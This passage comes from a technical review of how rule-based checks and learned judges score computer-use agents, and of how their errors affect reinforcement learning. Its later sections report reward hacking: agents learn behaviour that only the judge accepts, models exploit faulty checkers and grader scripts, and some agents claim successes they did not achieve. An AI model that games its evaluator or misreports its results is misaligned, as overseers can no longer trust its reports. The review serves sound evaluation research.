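| VeriCUA, prompted Judge | 45.71% | 20.27% |
| VeriCUA, trained Judge | 47.14% | 22.97% |

Reinforcement learning with the trained Judge's reward raised the agent's success rate by 3.21 points overall (nine tasks) and by 5.40 points on the held-out tasks (four tasks). Compared with training on the prompted Judge's reward, the gain was four tasks overall and two on the held-out set. The agent had not trained on the held-out tasks, but the Judge may have, because its own training set also contained 280 OSWorld tasks.

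The experiment did not include an agent trained with rule-based rewards, although OSWorld has a script for every task. Shi and colleagues compared script rewards with rewards from their own live verifier on the same tasks. Their agent reached 34.9% on OSWorld with the scripts and 34.0% with the verifier.

While VeriCUA was training the agent, the trained Judge also called the Probe to inspect the live device in only 4.28% of its decisions, so nearly all the rewards came from reading the record. The agent's improvement is therefore mainly evidence that training the Judge helps, and it provides little evidence about whether live inspection does.

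During this training, the Judge agreed with the scripts 81.4% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the prompted version. Its false-negative rate was 4.6%, down from 10.0%. These figures imply that in at least 13 of every 100 verdicts, the Judge accepted an attempt that the scripts marked as a failure.

### How probing can change the result

A verifier can alter the state it is supposed to check. For example, opening an unread email usually marks it as read, which matters if the task was to leave it unread. Shi and colleagues ran OSWorld-style scripts after each evaluation of their 321 attempts. After evaluations by judges that only looked at screenshots, 171 attempts passed the scripts, compared with between 152 and 164 after live inspection, depending on the model that ran the verifier. Differences between replays may explain some of this gap, but Shi and colleagues say that the verifiers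 may also have altered the environment.

They also used the results of scripts run after the verifier as the correct answers, so a verifier that damaged a correct result and then reported failure would count as right. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by recording the outcome before probing starts, but they rely only on written instructions to stop their Probe from changing anything.

Sun and colleagues enforce stricter limits. Their verifier can use only a fixed list of inspection commands, and the system compares the inspected files before and after. If the evidence is insufficient, the verifier abstains. On AndroidWorld it made a decision on 82% of attempts and was right in 95.1% of those cases. When it could inspect only the interface, it made a decision on 45%. Reading files and databases required administrator access to the emulator, and an online shop or bank won't provide such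 access to its own systems. A verifier for those services has to click through the same pages as the agent, where a wrong click could place another order.

Live inspection also takes time. One pass by this verifier took about 100 seconds, and VAGEN averaged 17.4 steps on Claude's attempts. The device can't start another task during that time unless developers save a copy of its state.

### Learning from executable checks

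VeriCUA still depends on hand-written rules. OSWorld's scripts determined which examples the Judge imitated, provided its reward during reinforcement learning and scored the final test. Cui and colleagues found that some OSWorld-Verified scripts reject valid solutions. When a script does this, the Judge can learn to reject them too, and the test will count that mistake as a correct verdict.

The Judge's transfer to phones and websites suggests that developers could write checks for one set of tasks and then use the Judge where no checks exist. But the tests on those platforms also used executable checks to determine the correct answers, so they covered only tasks for which someone could write a rule. They don't show how well the Judge handles the open-ended instructions that make learned evaluators attractive.

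## How often rules and judges are wrong

A test that treats a script's output as the correct answer can't detect the script's errors. Several research groups have therefore had people review attempts that rules or judges had already scored.

### Rules compared with people

For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 attempts by four agents at tasks from five web benchmarks. Six experts reviewed the attempts and decided which had succeeded. According to the experts, 83.8% of the attempts that the benchmarks' own rules accepted had succeeded (precision), but the rules accepted only 55.9% of the successful attempts (recall).

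One WebArena task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent replied in a full sentence that the closest park to Portland is Acadia National Park. The rule rejected the reply because it accepted only the exact text "Acadia National Park".

Mistakes by the rules can change the ranking of agents. According to the experts, GPT-4o completed 42.3% of the WebArena tasks and Qwen2.5-VL completed 33.3%. Under the rules, their scores were 25.6% and 29.5%, which put Qwen2.5-VL ahead.

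A more recent audit found the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran a GPT-5.5 agent on 165 WebArena tasks four times, in different configurations. Reviewers then checked every attempt the rules had rejected. In each run, they found between 9 and 14 real successes among the rejections, or 15.5% to 24.6% of all the successes in that run. Some answers were right but in the wrong format. In other cases, the agent had changed the website correctly but the rule didn't detect the change, or the agent ended a correct attempt with an action the rule didn't allow.

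The corrections also changed a conclusion about the agent. In one configuration, raising the limit from 15 steps to 25 seemed to reduce completed tasks from 49 to 43. The corrected totals were 58 and 57, so the extra steps made almost no difference.

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks. Two language models labelled all of them, and two groups of people labelled 104, including every case where the models disagreed.

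| Benchmark | Failures checked | Valid result rejected | Task impossible or broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |

Overall, 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In about two thirds of these cases, or 10.7% of all failure verdicts, the rule had rejected a valid result. The figures from Gan and colleagues imply a similar share, 8% to 11%. In the remaining cases the task was impossible, such as an OSWorld task about the battery level of a virtual machine that has no battery.

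WorkArena's clean record suggests that rules work best when a script can read the relevant fields directly, as it can for WorkArena's tasks, which involve records in the business platform ServiceNow. Rules also had 100% precision on WorkArena in AgentRewardBench. The longer tasks in WorkArena++, on the same platform, were harder to check. Experts judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 18.4% of them, but its success rate under the rules was only 8.1%.

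### Repairing OSWorld's checks

XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours checking the OSWorld benchmark before releasing it, according to the lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). Over the next fifteen months, other organisations reported about 300 problems, and a team of around ten people spent two months fixing them. To keep scores comparable, the team changed the checks where it could and rewrote instructions only when necessary.

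Many of the original checks were too narrow. One task asked for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and the check accepted only one way of treating the empty line between them. Others rejected spreadsheet formulas that were equivalent to the reference but written differently. The team had also marked some tasks as impossible that agents later completed, such as changing the background of VS Code by installing an extension. Some checks stopped working because websites had changed their layout or blocked automated visitors.

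After the repairs, the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed all 361 tasks in its version of the benchmark and judged that about 10% still had serious errors. In one, the user wanted rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of the month, but the check also required a pick-up and return time of noon. In another, the user wanted to zoom out "a little bit" from 260%, but the check accepted any lower zoom level, including an unreadable 10%.

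### Seventy-one disagreements

Wan and colleagues used a judge based on the coding agent Codex to assess about 1,000 attempts from OmniGUIRewardBench, a benchmark that takes its labels from rules. The judge and the rules disagreed on 71 attempts. A person reviewed these without knowing which verdict came from which source, and agreed with the judge on 48.

If the rules and the judge were right whenever they agreed, the rules were wrong on about 5% of all attempts and the judge on about 2%. Both figures are minimums, because the review could not find attempts that both had misjudged in the same way. The judge was also an expensive one that can investigate an attempt in many steps, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary VLM judge is more accurate than a rule.

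### Judges compared with people

None of the 12 judges that Lù and colleagues tested on AgentRewardBench reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the attempts that each one accepted were failures. Some later judges have passed 70%. WebJudge, a later judge, selects the most relevant screenshots before deciding whether an attempt succeeded. The table below converts precision and recall on this benchmark into mistakes per 100 attempts that really succeeded.

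| Evaluator | Successes rejected | Failures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark rules | 44 | 11 |
| GPT-4o judge | 17 | 36 |
| WebJudge with o4-mini | 52 | 10 |
| SeekJudge-9B | 21 | 28 |

The rules and the GPT-4o judge made almost the same number of mistakes, but the rules mostly rejected successes, while the judge mostly accepted failures. SeekJudge-9B made fewer mistakes than either, although it still accepted more than twice as many failures as the rules did. WebJudge, like the rules, mostly rejected successes, so judges aren't always lenient.

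OSReward, the benchmark by Sun and colleagues that the discussion of trajectory judges drew on, covers a wider range of software. Its tasks also include open-ended instructions that no script could check. The team built it as follows:

1. Annotators explored websites, Android phones, and Ubuntu and Windows desktops, and wrote about 1,500 instructions. Other annotators screened them and kept about 800.
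2. Agents based on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models attempted the tasks. Automatic filters removed attempts that had failed because of a frozen machine or a blocked website.
3. Three annotators judged each attempt independently. If they disagreed, two senior reviewers examined it together and decided.

This produced 1,019 labelled attempts, of which 43% were successes. The annotators applied a strict standard. If an agent gave a correct answer that it had not found or confirmed in the software, the attempt counted as a failure. The team then tested 27 judges, giving each one the agent's full text and the last five screenshots. These are the results for five of them:

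| Judge | Accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Accuracy on hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 97.5% | 80.3% | 59.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 80.9% | 87.2% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 96.8% | 69.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 99.8% | 46.3% | 31.1% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate of the 27 judges. Accepted failures outnumbered rejected successes by three to one across all the judges, and by about two to one among the strongest. The benchmark has 1.3 failures for every success, which explains only a small part of the imbalance.

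The hard set contains 284 attempts, mostly ones on which the three annotators had disagreed, and 70% of them are failures. Claude Opus 4.8 judged about 70% of the successes and 70% of the failures correctly. Its overall accuracy of 69.7% is no better than that of a judge that always answers "fail", but such a judge would get every success wrong. The weaker judges had much more serious problems. Qwen3-VL-30B caught only 1.5% of the hard failures, so it would be nearly useless for telling false reports of success from real ones.

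### What changes a judge's verdict

When Sun and colleagues removed the agent's text, accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points and 22.7% of verdicts changed, well above the 6% to 9% that changed when the same judge ran twice on the same input with some randomness in its output. When they removed only the agent's reasoning and kept the descriptions of its actions, accuracy fell by 1.8 points and 11.6% of verdicts changed. Much of the useful information is therefore in what the agent did, such as the words it typed, and a judge loses fairly little accuracy without the agent's reasoning.

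Voting has limited value because judges share mistakes. If three judges were each right 90% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right about 97% of the time. In practice, a vote among the top three judges was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone. On 99% of the attempts, at least one judge in the full pool was right, but a vote can't identify which one to trust. More reasoning time improved weak judges by a few percentage points and the strongest ones hardly at all.

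Changes to the judging procedure have had a larger effect. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, a judge for web tasks from Microsoft Research and the company Browserbase. It writes its criteria from the instruction alone, before it sees the attempt, so it can't fit them to what the agent did. It then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and gives them more weight than the agent's claims. A separate pass looks for harmful side effects, such as an item in the shopping cart that the user didn't ask for.

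Rosset and colleagues compared it with two earlier judges on attempts by Fara-7B, a small web agent. Their own experts labelled 140 attempts, and outside annotators labelled another 106. Each cell in the table gives the share of failures the judge accepted, then the share of successes it rejected.

| Judge and model | 140 internal attempts | 106 external attempts |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 45% / 24% | 60% / 12% |
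| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 10% / 44% | 28% / 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% / 33% | 40% / 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% / 57% | 26% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% / 32% | 8% / 31% |

With a stronger model, the two earlier judges accepted fewer failures but rejected more successes. With the same model, the Universal Verifier accepted fewer failures than either. Its 1% on the internal attempts is probably too optimistic because the team had used those attempts to develop the verifier, so the external attempts are a fairer test.

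Even a false positive rate of 8% can leave many failures among the accepted attempts if the agent usually fails. The reported scores imply that only about one in six of the external attempts succeeded, so more than a third of the attempts that the Universal Verifier accepted were failures. The same judge would have much higher precision with an agent that succeeded more often.

### How reliable the human labels are

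People also disagree about whether an agent has succeeded. When a second annotator reviewed the GPT-4o agent's WebArena attempts for AgentRewardBench, the two annotators agreed 89.3% of the time. Rosset and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. On the external attempts, kappa was between 0.53 and 0.57 for pairs of annotators, and 0.58 between the Universal Verifier and the annotators' combined labels.

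Human reviewers can also be too lenient. The outside annotators gave their verdicts, then read the Universal Verifier's reasoning and could reconsider. They changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Many had probably missed a mistake that the verifier detected, though some may have deferred to it.

Rosset and colleagues also reviewed 30 attempts that the AgentRewardBench experts had labelled as successes, and considered 8 of them failures. Part of this disagreement may come from different definitions of success. AgentRewardBench records side effects separately from success, while the Universal Verifier's guidelines treat most unrequested side effects as a reason to fail the attempt. If an agent buys the right product but adds a warranty the user didn't ask for, the attempt could reasonably be labelled a success under AgentRewardBench and a failure under the Universal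 Verifier's guidelines.

An independent expert judged all 278 attempts in CUAStepBench, a human-labelled benchmark from Wan and colleagues, using the same information that a judge model receives, and was right 80.9% of the time. The expert's F1 was 82.2%, compared with 77.9% for the Codex judge and 74.2% for SeekJudge-9B.

These scores don't represent ordinary attempts, because the team ran SeekJudge with large models on the candidates and kept those for which SeekJudge found little convincing evidence of either success or failure. The Codex judge's score may also be slightly too high, because Codex had flagged 51 labels for review. Human annotators then corrected 12 of them and removed 7 disputed cases.

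### Why rules reject successes and judges accept failures

A state check is likely to reject a correct result that whoever wrote it didn't anticipate, because a result must meet every condition to pass. The check is less likely to accept a failed attempt, for the same reason, unless it is as loose as the one for the zoom level.

A judge, by contrast, can wrongly accept a failed attempt because most of it looks like a success, as with attempt B in the alarm task. In one case from Lù and colleagues, the user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped. The GPT-4o judge described the cereal as purchased and accepted the attempt.

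The judge can also repeat the agent's own errors in its verdict. Another agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. A third agent had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened the second product in the first row but described it as the correct one, and the judge accepted the description.

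Developers can shift either tendency by loosening a check to accept more solutions, at the risk of accepting more failures, or by giving a judge stricter instructions. Tests on single actions show that these instructions can have a large effect.

### Accuracy on single steps

CUARewardBench contains 346 labelled actions from attempts at desktop tasks, chosen because they clearly helped or harmed the attempt. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* reports how GPT-5 scored these actions with two different prompts:

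| Prompt | Good actions accepted | Bad actions rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-Reflector | 92.3% | 61.6% | 77.7% |
| SEAgent's World State Model | 64.8% | 86.0% | 74.9% |

On the same actions, the second prompt reduced the share of bad actions that GPT-5 accepted from 38% to 14%, but raised the share of good actions it rejected from 8% to 35%. The prompt therefore greatly changed the kind of mistake GPT-5 made, with little effect on its overall accuracy.

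The adaptive-group method scored 81.3%, and SEAgent's trained World State Model scored 54.9%. Based on the published figures, accepting every action would have scored about 53%.

Finding the mistakes in a complete attempt is harder than classifying a few important actions. In CUAStepBench, people labelled every executed step, 5,634 in total, and only about 500 were errors. A scorer that accepted every step would therefore be about 91% accurate without finding a single mistake. Wan and colleagues instead measured how well each system identified the errors:

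| System | Precision on error steps | Recall on error steps | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge, DeepSeek and Gemini models | 48.7% | 43.0% | 45.7% |
| SeekJudge-9B | 44.5% | 33.1% | 38.0% |
| CUAJudge, GPT-5-mini | 49.5% | 30.6% | 37.9% |
| OS-Themis, Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.0% | 14.2% | 15.5% |

Even the best system missed 57% of the errors, and about half of its flags were correct. CUAJudge and OS-Themis don't normally label steps, so the team gave them SeekJudge's prompt, which may have put them at a disadvantage. The attempts were also harder than usual. Still, these results are well below the same systems' scores for whole attempts, so a system that judges whole attempts reliably may not judge individual steps reliably.

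### Agreement with a rule is not accuracy

Many tests of judges use a benchmark's own rule-based checks as the correct answers, which can be misleading, as the AgentRewardBench results show. On WebArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 55.1% of the tasks according to the experts but 30.8% according to the rules, so the two disagreed on at least 24% of the attempts. A judge that always matched the experts would agree with the rules on at most 76% of the attempts and would wrongly appear far too lenient.

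OmniGUIRewardBench has the same limitation. Rules score 100% on it because its labels came from those rules. Going by the 71 disagreements, a perfect judge would score only about 95%.

The problem also affects the results for live verifiers. *VeriCUA*, by Sun and colleagues at Google and the University of Hong Kong, used the official evaluators of AndroidWorld, OSWorld and the scientific benchmark ScienceBoard as the correct answers for its tests on live devices. Its verifier's 95.1% on decided AndroidWorld attempts therefore measures agreement with the official evaluator. This may be close to the verifier's real accuracy if that evaluator is good, but the test can't confirm it.

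Better rules make such comparisons more informative. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes WebArena-Verified, a repaired version of WebArena with audited tasks and reference answers, deterministic checks, and a record of changes to the data.

Benchmarks that use a judge for their official scores can instead score agents too high. WebVoyager's own judge passed a GPT-5 agent on 90.6% of the tasks, while the Universal Verifier passed it on only 71.0%. The Universal Verifier also makes mistakes, but it rarely accepted failures when compared with human judgments, which suggests that the official score was too high.

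### Why desktop tasks are the hardest to judge

The best judges that Sun and colleagues tested agreed with existing benchmarks' scripts on about 90% of phone attempts, slightly fewer web attempts, and about three quarters of desktop attempts. The team attributes the lower agreement on desktop to the judges' leniency. Script errors probably explain part of it too, since Dong and colleagues found that 14% of the OSWorld failures they checked were valid solutions.

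The human labels in OSReward avoid this ambiguity, and they also suggest that desktop tasks are harder to judge. On the hard set, judges were least accurate on Windows and most accurate on phones. Desktop attempts in the benchmark can run to 100 steps, while many phone tasks take about a dozen. Desktop work also depends more on files and settings that may never appear in a screenshot. Even when the evidence was on the screen, judges often missed it. They were worse at detecting failures caused by the agent misreading the screen than those caused by poor planning, which often show in the agent's text.

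The ranking of platforms varies between tests. In the other VeriCUA study, GPT-5.4, prompted as a live verifier, agreed with the scripts more often on desktop tasks than on phone or web tasks. It could request an inspection of the live desktop, which may have made those tasks easier to judge. The tasks, agents and quality of the scripts also differed, so this result can't establish which platform is easiest to judge.

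## What a wrong reward does to training

One wrong verdict changes the advantages of all four attempts in the alarm task, because GRPO compares each attempt with the others:

| Attempt | Correct rewards | Judge accepts B | Rule rejects C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct alarm | +1 | +0.58 | +1.73 |
| B: alarm rings every day | −1 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| C: correct alarm, unusual route | +1 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
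| D: no alarm | −1 | −1.73 | −0.58 |

If a judge accepts B, training reinforces selecting every day of the week as strongly as selecting Monday to Friday. If a rule rejects C, training discourages opening the clock app through the search bar as strongly as it discourages B's mistake. In both cases the advantage has the wrong sign, so the agent learns the opposite of what it should from that attempt.

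### Whether false negatives only slow learning

A common claim is that accepting a failure teaches bad behaviour, while rejecting a success (a false negative) only slows learning. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) make a similar argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, reasoning that false negatives mainly make rewards less frequent.

Filtered behaviour cloning only discards a rejected attempt, but GRPO can give it a negative advantage, as it does with C (−0.58). PPO can do the same. If its value model predicts a 50% chance of success and the evaluator rejects a successful attempt, the reward falls 0.5 short of the prediction and the advantage is negative.

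The damage from a wrong reward depends on how hard the task is. If all eight attempts in a group fail and a judge accepts one, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65. If all eight succeed and a rule rejects one, that attempt gets −2.65. Correct rewards would have produced no update in either group. False positives therefore do the most harm on tasks the agent can't yet do, and false negatives on tasks it has almost mastered. If only one attempt in the group succeeds and the evaluator rejects it, every reward is 0 and the agent learns nothing.

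Random errors partly cancel out over many groups. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO with an evaluator whose errors are independent of everything except whether the attempt succeeded. The direction of learning then depends on a single number:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

If J is above 0, successful attempts get higher advantages than failed ones on average, and the policy improves. If J is 0, training doesn't push the policy in any consistent direction, and if J is negative, the policy gets worse. In this model, both kinds of error reduce J equally, and they only slow learning as long as J stays positive.

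Training runs are finite, so slower learning usually means a worse agent. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) give the scores from Rad and colleagues' programming experiments at J = 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

False negatives can also lower the level at which learning stops. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, proved that either kind of error does this when training includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model, because the weakened reward has less force against the penalty. They also trained small language models on school mathematics with two existing reward models:

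| Reward model | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | J | Llama-3.2-1B accuracy | Qwen3-0.6B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2% | 39% | 0.59 | 52.5% | 70.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 22% | 32% | 0.46 | 64.0% | 72.6% |

AceMath accepted far fewer failures and had the higher J, yet both language models did worse with it.

Other experiments found more harm from false positives. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), the average score over six benchmarks fell from 48.4 to 47.8 with 10% false negatives and to 46.8 with 10% false positives. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compared two model-based verifiers for code. The smaller one accepted most correct programs but also more wrong ones, and the policy trained with it peaked at 0.704, against 0.871 with the larger one. With one run per verifier, the comparison can't isolate the effect of false positives, a limitation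 stated in the paper. All these experiments used mathematics or code, so they are indirect evidence about GUI agents. They suggest that false positives often do more harm, but they don't support treating false negatives as harmless.

### The same judge gives worse rewards to a weaker agent

The share of rewards that an agent deserves is the judge's precision, which rises with the agent's success rate:

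share of rewards deserved = (s × a) / (s × a + (1 − s) × f)

Here s is the agent's success rate, a is the share of successes the judge accepts, and f is the share of failures it accepts. Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate judge that Sun and colleagues tested on OSReward, accepted 91.1% of successes and rejected 88.9% of failures. With those rates, its verdicts would be right this often:

| Agent's success rate | Accepted attempts that succeeded | Rejected attempts that failed |
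|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 99% |
| 30% | 78% | 96% |
| 50% | 89% | 91% |
| 80% | 97% | 71% |

Even with this judge, an agent that succeeds 10% of the time gets more undeserved rewards than deserved ones. At the judge's error rates on OSReward's hard set, only about 20% of the rewards would be deserved. As the agent improves, a larger share of its rewards is deserved, but more of the attempts the judge rejects are successes, reaching 29% when the agent succeeds 80% of the time.

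Training can still work when half the rewards go to failed attempts. The reward model rewards 91% of successes and 11% of failures, so J, the difference between these rates, is 0.80 whatever the agent's success rate. The errors do weaken the update. In El Mansouri and colleagues' analysis of GRPO, the update keeps a fraction of its strength equal to J times the standard deviation of the true rewards, divided by that of the observed rewards. That fraction is about 61% at a success rate of 10% and 80% at a success rate of 50%.

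Hard tasks also produce updates that shouldn't happen. With eight attempts per group and a 10% chance of success on each, 43% of groups contain no success. If the judge's errors are independent, it accepts at least one failure in 61% of those groups, so the agent would learn only from false successes in about a quarter of all groups. These updates mostly cancel out when the errors are random, but they add up when the judge keeps accepting the same kind of failure.

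### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know how often a judge is wrong, they can adjust its rewards so that they are right on average. Let f be the share of failures it accepts and m the share of successes it rejects. The average reward is f for a failed attempt and 1 − m for a successful one, so:

average observed reward = f + (1 − f − m) × true reward

Rearranging this gives the correction that Sumyk and Kosovan used:

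corrected reward = (observed reward − f) / (1 − f − m)

With Claude Opus 4.8's error rates, the corrected reward is 1.11 for an accepted attempt and −0.14 for a rejected one. Successful attempts then average 1 and failed attempts average 0. The correction doesn't identify individual mistakes, so B also gets 1.11 if the judge accepts it.

*Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020) had already applied this idea to reinforcement learning and showed that it makes rewards more variable, especially as the sum of the two error rates approaches 1. If the rates add up to 0.9, for example, the formula divides by 0.1 and magnifies every difference between rewards tenfold.

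Sumyk and Kosovan's judge was Qwen2-VL-7B, which saw only the instruction and the final screenshot. They wrote 7,560 tasks for macOS, Windows and Linux and set aside a third of them to measure the judge's error rates on each system. They then trained UI-TARS agents with PPO, one for each system:

| Benchmark | Before training | Raw rewards | Corrected rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |
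| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |

Corrected rewards gave the best result on all three benchmarks. On OSWorld, however, raw rewards accounted for 13.5 of the 14.9 points gained. Sumyk and Kosovan write in their conclusion that raw rewards slightly reduced performance there, which contradicts their results. When they trained a single agent for all three systems, the correction added only 1.4 to 2.0 points.

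It is also unclear why the correction helped as much as it did on Windows. For any one system, the correction applies the same linear formula to every reward. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that such a change makes no difference to policy-gradient methods in expectation, though it can affect the stability of PPO in practice. They report no repeated runs, so chance may explain part of the improvement.

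### Why the correction cancels under GRPO

GRPO removes the correction completely if every attempt in a group gets the same formula. Subtracting f lowers each reward and the group mean by the same amount. Dividing by 1 − f − m then stretches the distance from the mean and the standard deviation equally:

advantage = (corrected reward − corrected mean) / corrected standard deviation = (observed reward − observed mean) / observed standard deviation

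If the judge accepts A, B and C in the alarm task, their corrected rewards are 1.11 each and D's is −0.14. B's advantage is still +0.58.

El Mansouri and colleagues proved this and changed the denominator to get around it. They divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would have been with correct rewards. The estimate starts from the variance of the corrected rewards and subtracts the part that comes from the judge's errors:

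estimated true variance = variance of corrected rewards − [s × m(1 − m) + (1 − s) × f(1 − f)] / (1 − f − m)²

Here s is the group's mean corrected reward, which estimates its success rate. The correction offsets the weaker updates that errors cause, but it can't reverse a wrong sign because the denominator is always positive. In the alarm example, B's advantage rises from +0.58 to about +0.61, so this mistake has slightly more influence than before. The method depends on correct verdicts outweighing such mistakes over many groups.

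El Mansouri and colleagues tested it with Qwen3-0.6B on school mathematics:

| Reward model | No correction | Corrected rewards only | Corrected rewards and denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |

The full method did best with both reward models. But the first two columns should match, since the proof shows that correcting only the rewards changes nothing. They differ by 3.7 points with one reward model, which is more than the full method gained with either, so the gains may be within the normal variation between runs. The evidence is better for Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With Dr. GRPO, the correction improved accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points in all four combinations of language model and reward model.

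### Errors that a policy can repeat

These corrections assume that every failed attempt is equally likely to fool the judge, but some failures are much more convincing than others. Qwen3-VL-30B had a J of about 0.46 on the whole of OSReward but almost exactly 0 on the hard set, so it would give a policy some useful direction overall but almost none on the hard cases. Even Claude Opus 4.8's J fell from 0.80 overall to 0.40 on the hard set.

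Suppose a judge's decisions don't depend on which days an alarm repeats. Other things being equal, it accepts A and B equally often, so the reward favours neither. But if B's confident report makes the judge more likely to accept it, B gets a higher average reward than A, and training makes B more common. The judge's average error rates could still look good, because they cover many other tasks.

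Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model was trained on arithmetic with deliberately faulty checkers. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When it rewarded answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. Another fault worked only half the time, and the model didn't learn to exploit it. The damage depended on how often the model initially produced answers that triggered the fault and how much more reward those answers earned.

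*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared random and systematic reward errors. Correct rewards raised a small language model's score on a mathematics test from a baseline of 18.3% to 44.4%. Flipping 10% of the rewards at random had no measurable effect, and the two runs kept 91% and 106% of that gain. When the rewards came from a checker that tested only the answer's format, the gains were 30% and 16% as large as with correct rewards.

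The same thing can happen with a judge that reads images. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot to assemble a nut, with a VLM judging success. The VLM's reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The VLM often reported success as soon as the robot picked up the nut.

### Measuring reward hacking in GUI training

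Wan and colleagues measured this effect in GUI agents while testing SeekJudge. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B agents for 75 steps on OSWorld tasks in Chrome, the presentation program Impress and the operating system's own tools. Each training attempt received one verdict from the judge that supplied the reward and another from OSWorld's script. If an agent learns behaviour that only the judge accepts, its pass rate under the judge rises faster than its pass rate under the script. The table gives changes in percentage points, averaged over the three domains:

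| Source of reward | Rise in judged pass rate | Rise in rule-measured pass rate | Judged minus rule-measured, start | Judged minus rule-measured, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | −7.4 | +17.7 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | +8.2 | +12.4 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | −16.9 | −13.9 |
| Rules | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0 | 0 |

The rules confirmed only about a sixth of the apparent improvement under CUAJudge, a judge that reads many screenshots in one pass, and about two thirds under SeekJudge and OS-Themis. OS-Themis remained stricter than the rules throughout and had the smallest unconfirmed rise, but its agents also improved the least.

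CUAJudge accepted fewer attempts than the rules did at the start of training and many more by the end. A test before training would have suggested that CUAJudge was strict. A noise correction based on that test would have used the wrong error rates by the end, a risk Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge in their own method.

The OSWorld scripts used to measure improvement in this experiment are themselves hand-written rules, so some of the improvement they did not confirm may be real. If the scripts reject valid solutions as often as Dong and colleagues found, those rejections could plausibly explain SeekJudge's 4.2-point gap, but probably not CUAJudge's 25-point gap. SeekJudge also had an advantage because the same scripts supplied the labels for its trajectory score.

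The zero for rules doesn't measure whether agents exploit them, because the experiment compared the rules with themselves. Fixed code can reward the wrong behaviour just as consistently as a reward model can. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of script-based graders for tool-using agents in which 13 leading models exploited the scripts in 0% to 22.3% of cases.

### Making the judge stricter

One defence is to accept fewer attempts. Developers can raise the threshold on a judge's score, change its instructions, or require several verdicts to agree, as ZeroGUI does. This helps most when the agent rarely succeeds. Suppose the agent succeeds 10% of the time and the judge accepts 70% of those successes. For 90% of rewards to go to real successes, the judge can accept only about 0.9% of failures.

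Gumbsch and colleagues adjusted their judge's instructions automatically, using a few demonstrations of the robot's task. One model proposed new wording, and the system kept it if it improved this score:

score = share of failures rejected + 0.01 × share of successes accepted

The tiny weight on successes makes avoiding false positives almost the only goal, so a judge that rejects everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. Gumbsch and colleagues found that the search rarely recovered once it reached a prompt that produced such a judge, so they ran it several times with different starting points and models and kept the best result.

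A less extreme version of this problem affects any strict judge. AceMath's low false-positive rate didn't make it the better reward model, and OS-Themis's strictness came with little improvement in the agents. The base rates also suggest that one threshold won't suit a whole training run. A strict threshold makes more sense early on, when most accepted attempts might be failures. Later, false negatives become a larger share of the mistakes, and the same threshold may start to reject many good attempts.

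### Retraining the judge as the agent changes

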